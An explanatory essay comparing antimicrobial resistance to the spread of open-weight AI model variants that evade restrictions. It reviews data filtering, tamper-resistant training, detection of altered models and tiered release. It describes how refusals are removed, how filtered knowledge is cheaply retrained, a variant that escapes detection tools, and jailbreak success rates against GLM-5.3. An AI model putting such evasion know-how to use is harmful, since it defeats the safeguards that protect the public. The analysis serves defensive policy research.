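An infection usually begins with a small number of microbes, which multiply for hours or days before the person feels ill. A drug taken after symptoms appear therefore acts on a huge population that may already contain resistant mutants and can already infect other people. A vaccinated person's immune system attacks the microbes while there are still few of them. In animal experiments, vaccination cut the peak number of tuberculosis bacteria 100- to 100,000-fold and the amount of measles virus at least 1,000-fold.

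Early action lowers N0 in the rescue formula, the size of the population when the threat arrives. A smaller population has fewer resistant copies to begin with and produces fewer later. In the moderate case with one resistant copy in every thousand, cutting the population to a hundredth of its size lowers the chance of rescue from 64% to 1%.

Kennedy and Read's clearest example of the effect of timing is zidovudine, an HIV drug. The virus routinely became resistant in HIV patients who took only zidovudine, but when health workers took the drug just after possible exposure, their risk of infection fell fivefold. The comparison isn't exact, because one result concerns resistance and the other infection. If resistant strains are already circulating, early treatment can help them spread.

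### Attacking several targets at once

Suppose one microbe in a million has a change that makes it resistant to drug A, and one in a million has a different change that makes it resistant to drug B. If the two changes occur independently, one microbe in a trillion has both. A population of a billion would contain about 1,000 microbes resistant to each drug, but would have only a 0.1% chance of containing one resistant to both.

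Drug combinations matter greatly for HIV because it mutates so often. Alexander and colleagues cite an estimate that every possible single-letter change to its genetic code arises many times a day in an untreated patient. One such change is often enough to defeat a single drug. According to Kennedy and Read, combinations have largely prevented resistance from evolving within HIV and tuberculosis patients who take every dose.

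The benefit disappears if a single one-in-a-million change defeats both drugs, because about 1,000 microbes then survive the combination. Biologists call this cross-resistance. Even if only one microbe in 100 million has such a change, about ten survive, which is 10,000 times as many as expected if resistance to each drug required a separate, independent change.

A bacterium that infects farmed salmon and trout escaped a vaccine through single mutations. In each of four separate lineages, one mutation disabled the same pathway and made several of the immune system's attacks ineffective at once. The hepatitis B vaccine has a related weakness, since its protection depends almost entirely on one site of nine amino acids, and several single mutations can change that site enough for the virus to escape. The vaccines against Marek's disease, a viral disease of chickens, prevented illness but didn't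 act early enough to stop the virus from multiplying and spreading, and it evolved around two generations of them.

These failures fit Kennedy and Read's explanation, but they already knew about the failures when they proposed it. They also acknowledge that vaccine developers may have succeeded mainly against microbes that change little. In *Monitor for COVID-19 vaccine resistance evolution during clinical trials*, Kennedy and Read (2020) stress that vaccine resistance can evolve and recommend checking samples from vaccine trials for early signs of it.

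A control may also last longer if there are fewer ways to defeat it. *Evolutionary rescue on genotypic fitness landscapes* (Wahl and Campos, 2023) modelled populations that had the same total number of mutations but different numbers of possible kinds. The chance of rescue, meaning that a population avoids extinction by adapting, rose steadily with the number of kinds available. If each kind of mutation has a 10% chance of being useful, a population with only one kind available has a 90% chance of being unable to adapt, however often that mutation occurs. With 20 kinds available, the chance that none is useful falls to 12%. By analogy, blocking a widely used method of evasion may achieve more than removing individual files.

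### Filtering dangerous material from training data

For AI models, the closest equivalent to early action is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that a model never learns it. Trained refusals leave the dangerous knowledge in the model, and it becomes available as soon as someone removes the refusals. If someone removes the refusals from a filtered model, it still lacks the knowledge needed to give a useful answer. In the rescue formula, filtering lowers u, because fewer of the altered copies have the dangerous ability. Filtering has no effect on variants of older models that already have that ability.

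In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. A second version passed some of the flagged documents to a small AI classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. This version used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

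The researchers then asked the models questions about biology relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the standard test, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The filtered models knew much less of this material than the unfiltered one and did about as well on unrelated subjects.

They next tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on relevant scientific papers. The filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. That was more than ten times as much training as safeguards added after the initial training had withstood. Training on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid those added safeguards but didn't restore the filtered knowledge, so filtering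 also protects against losing the restriction by accident.

Ten thousand steps is inexpensive, however. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing. They assume that a suitable dataset is available and note that some people would lack the skill to use it. How long filtering lasts may therefore depend more on how hard the missing material is to find than on the price of computing.

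Their own experiment used models that learn patterns in protein sequences. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and barely affected their other abilities. The effect was stronger in larger models. But training on the missing sequences restored the lost performance. This cost more for larger models, but no more than about $80 even for the largest, which had 3 billion parameters.

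### Suppressing knowledge during training

A newer method adds a second barrier during the original training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested it in *DETER*, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They filtered medical documents out of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they also took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to train on to match an unfiltered one.

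| Parameters in the model | Tokens needed after filtering alone | Tokens needed after filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The growing ratio is encouraging, but the largest model still needed little additional training to recover, about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion tokens in its original training. These figures can't be compared directly with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two studies used different subjects and measures of recovery. The method also somewhat damaged the models' knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine. Nobody has shown whether the ratio keeps rising in models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

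### What filtering can't remove

Filtering training data seems to work best when a developer removes an entire scientific field. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) find that the effects are less durable for narrow scientific topics and for general tendencies such as toxicity. They consider it an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones. For example, attacking and defending computers require much of the same knowledge.

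A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. An additional safeguard, applied after training, made the models worse at using such passages, but no combination of safeguards withstood both further training and supplied passages together. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right document may not gain much from having a model read it, though a model could still help if the person doesn't understand the document.

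### Tamper-resistant safeguards

Developers can also train a finished model so that its safeguards survive later changes. This too lowers u in the rescue formula, because attempts to make an evading variant succeed less often.

Developers often report that these methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. In tests by other teams, even the best have withstood only several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Most of the tests also cover only further training, not other changes such as merging and compression, so actual resistance may be even lower.

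Tamper resistance and combinations of drugs both add obstacles to evasion, but the arithmetic is different. Random mutations have to coincide to overcome several drugs, so their probabilities multiply. The maker of an evading model variant can deal with obstacles one at a time, so the costs only add up. If removing a model's refusals costs $200 and restoring filtered knowledge costs $100, doing both costs about $300. The maker's probabilities multiply only where success is uncertain and the maker can't keep trying.

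Raising the cost of making an evading variant still reduces the number of people who can make one, but it may not help much if the remaining makers are more capable. Ten makers who each have a 10% chance of producing a lasting variant have a 65% chance of producing at least one, the same as 1,055 makers who each have a 0.1% chance. Once one maker publishes a lasting variant, others can download it.

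Tamper resistance should therefore be most useful against people who would make a variant only for themselves, and against accidental damage. It would be much more valuable if tampering cost nearly as much as training a new model, but no published method has come close to that in outside tests.

### Which safeguards fail together?

Safeguards inside and outside a model can work like a combination of drugs if they fail independently. If a safeguard in the model stops 90% of attempts at a harmful use, and a separate check outside it stops 90% of the rest, 1% get through. But if 5% of attempts use a method that avoids both safeguards, about 6% get through.

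The most common form of cross-resistance for open-weight models is having a private copy. A person who runs a model on their own computer avoids account checks, bans by hosts and monitoring by the developer at once. They can also switch off filters that the developer released with the model. Adding more safeguards of this kind does little to stop someone who already has the file. The table shows which measures still work.

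| Measure | Effect in the rescue formula | Does it still work on a private copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Lowers u | Yes, until someone trains the knowledge back in |
| Tamper-resistant training | Lowers u | Yes, but outside tests have defeated it quickly |
| Removal by a host | Raises r | No |
| Detection of altered models by a host | Lowers p0 before a ban starts and s − r afterwards | No |
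| Defences outside the model, such as checks on DNA orders | Lowers s, because evasion brings less benefit | Yes |

The last of these depends least on which model is used. Tse and colleagues give the example of requiring DNA synthesis companies to check the sequences customers order. The check applies whichever model a customer used, and even if they used none. Fixing a software flaw likewise protects against every model that could have exploited it. These defences limit the harm done by variants that evade restrictions, even when they don't reduce the number of those variants, but each defence covers only a particular kind of harm.

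### Detecting altered models

A host could detect variants that evade restrictions by examining the models instead of relying on their makers' descriptions. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) presents a tool that measures how clearly a model's internal activity separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Safety training usually creates a clear separation, and some ways of removing refusals reduce it. The scan takes 10 to 40 seconds per model.

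The tool classified 10 of 14 models correctly (71%). With so few models, the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 42% to 92%. The tool also flagged an official Mistral model that complied with 95% of harmful requests, so it can find weak safeguards in models that nobody has advertised as unsafe. A second test, which compares a model with a verified copy of the original, can catch some variants that the first test misses.

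One variant complied with 97% of harmful requests, but neither test detected it because its internal activity still resembled the original model's. If hosts relied on these tests, such variants would probably become more common, much as Ofria's digital organisms evolved to get past his test.

False alarms would be another problem. If a host had 100,000 language models, 4,000 of which lacked safeguards, a tool that misclassified 29% of the models with safeguards and 29% of those without would correctly flag 2,840 models and wrongly flag 27,840. More than nine in ten of the flagged models would have safeguards, so the host couldn't delete flagged models automatically. It could use the tool to choose which models to test more thoroughly.

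Other tools trace a model's descent from its parameters, or look for a hidden mark the developer put there. Tse and colleagues report that people can defeat both kinds of tool with some effort. These tools could still help a host find copies of a variant it has already banned, which is easier than deciding whether an unknown model is dangerous. They would work especially well against redistributors, because a few accounts make so many of the copies.

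### Could lawful access act as a refuge?

Some farmers grow crops engineered to produce a protein that kills insect pests. If every field contained these crops, only resistant insects would survive to breed. Farmers therefore plant some ordinary crops nearby as a refuge, where insects without resistance survive and mate with the few resistant ones. This works best when an insect needs two copies of the resistance gene, one from each parent, to survive on the engineered crop. If the refuge produces 500 ordinary insects for every resistant survivor, nearly all the resistant insects find ordinary mates. Their offspring inherit only one copy of the gene and die if they feed on the engineered crop.

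AI models don't mate, so they have no equivalent of this way of diluting resistance. But leaving part of a population unexposed can slow the spread of resistance even without mating. Kennedy and Read describe treatment mosaics, in which doctors give different drugs to different patients. Resistance to one drug helps a microbe only in the patients who take that drug, so that resistance spreads more slowly. It may even decline if it puts microbes at a disadvantage in the other patients.

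For AI models, a refuge could be a service that gives verified users, such as security researchers, lawful access to abilities blocked in the public version. Those users would have less reason to download an evading variant, which would lower s, the advantage of evading. In an invented example, an evading variant gains 10% a month among users without lawful access and loses 5% a month among users with it. The variant grows 2.5% a month overall if half of potential users have lawful access, and stops growing if two-thirds do.

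The idea that lawful access reduces demand for evading variants is a conjecture that no published study appears to have tested. It is plausible for people who defend computer systems, since refusals sometimes obstruct their work. It is less plausible for people who want privacy or sexual role-play, and anyone with a harmful purpose should fail the verification checks. Lawful access could therefore reduce overall demand without affecting the most dangerous users. Researchers could test the idea by tracking downloads of evading variants popular for security work before and after a large programme of verified access opens.

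Developers have already proposed or tried some forms of lawful access for other reasons. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that the developer of a closed model could offer a filtered version to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This is good evidence that lawful access helps defenders, but it is not evidence about demand for model variants that evade restrictions.

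### Delayed and tiered release

Developers can also delay publishing a model's parameters. Until they publish them, outsiders have no copies to alter, so N0 is zero. This protection ends on publication. A delay gives people time to strengthen defences outside the model, but the model's own safeguards become more durable only if the developer uses the time to improve them.

The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the parameters because the model had become better than planned at finding security flaws. It published them on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). According to Tse and colleagues, security partners tested the model first, and other users then gained access through Z.ai's own service before the company released the parameters.

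A month later, Fasano and colleagues, who tested GLM-5.3 for Anthropic, reported that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and Z.ai helped write the framework that presents the release as a good example, so both have an interest in how people see the release. Both accounts can be true, because a careful release procedure can still end with weak safeguards. The Anthropic researchers regard GLM-5.3 as comparable to Mythos Preview at building attacks. If they are right, early access to Mythos gave defenders a lead of only four or five months over anyone with enough hardware to run GLM-5.3.

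Tse and colleagues propose three tiers of release:

- Developers publish a model's parameters if the risk is acceptable even after someone has removed its safeguards.
- If the risk is tolerable only with additional measures, they release the model in stages or restrict access to approved users.
- If the model crosses a limit for unacceptable risk, they suspend the release.

Under this scheme, developers would judge a model by what its variants could do. Few developers report doing so. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported trying to make it dangerous before release.

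Developers can also use technical compromises between open and closed models. They can publish most of a model's parameters and keep the rest on their own servers, so that nobody can run the model without their help. This makes the model slower, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. Developers can also encrypt a model so that only approved requests work, but this is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, far smaller than the leading ones.

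### What restrictions cost

Any restriction could reduce the benefits of open-weight models. Some research into how models work and how to make them safe requires direct access to their parameters. Outside researchers can test a developer's claims, and much of the evidence about weak safeguards comes from such tests. Hospitals and other organisations can run a model without sending confidential data to another company. People can adapt models to languages that large developers neglect. Open models also make users less dependent on a few companies and let defenders study and repair systems on their own computers.

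According to Tse and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that these benefits may outweigh the additional risk of releasing a model openly. That risk depends on what is already available. If an equally capable model without safeguards is easy to download, withholding another prevents little harm but still deprives people of its benefits. The argument for withholding is strongest for a model that would be the first of its kind, because a developer can release a closed model later but can't recall an open one.

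Different measures burden different people. Filtering training data affects everyone who needs the missing knowledge, including biologists and doctors, and even a careful filter removes some harmless documents. But ordinary users don't have to identify themselves or ask for permission. Verified access keeps the knowledge available but takes time and favours people at well-known institutions. Making a model run only on special secure hardware could be too expensive for small developers.

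Rules can vary with the size of the company or the ability of the model. GLM-5.3's licence requires a security review only from organisations that have annual revenue above $10 billion and want to offer the model as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). This spares small developers but also lets a small company offer an altered version without a review. Tse and colleagues recommend simpler tests for models much less capable than the leading ones, and the most thorough tests for any open model that would surpass the best closed ones.

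Excluding too many legitimate users could also make a restriction easier to evade. If the refuge conjecture is right, an independent researcher who fails an identity check or waits months for approval becomes another potential user of a variant that evades the restriction. A developer could find out how often this happens by asking rejected applicants which model they used instead.
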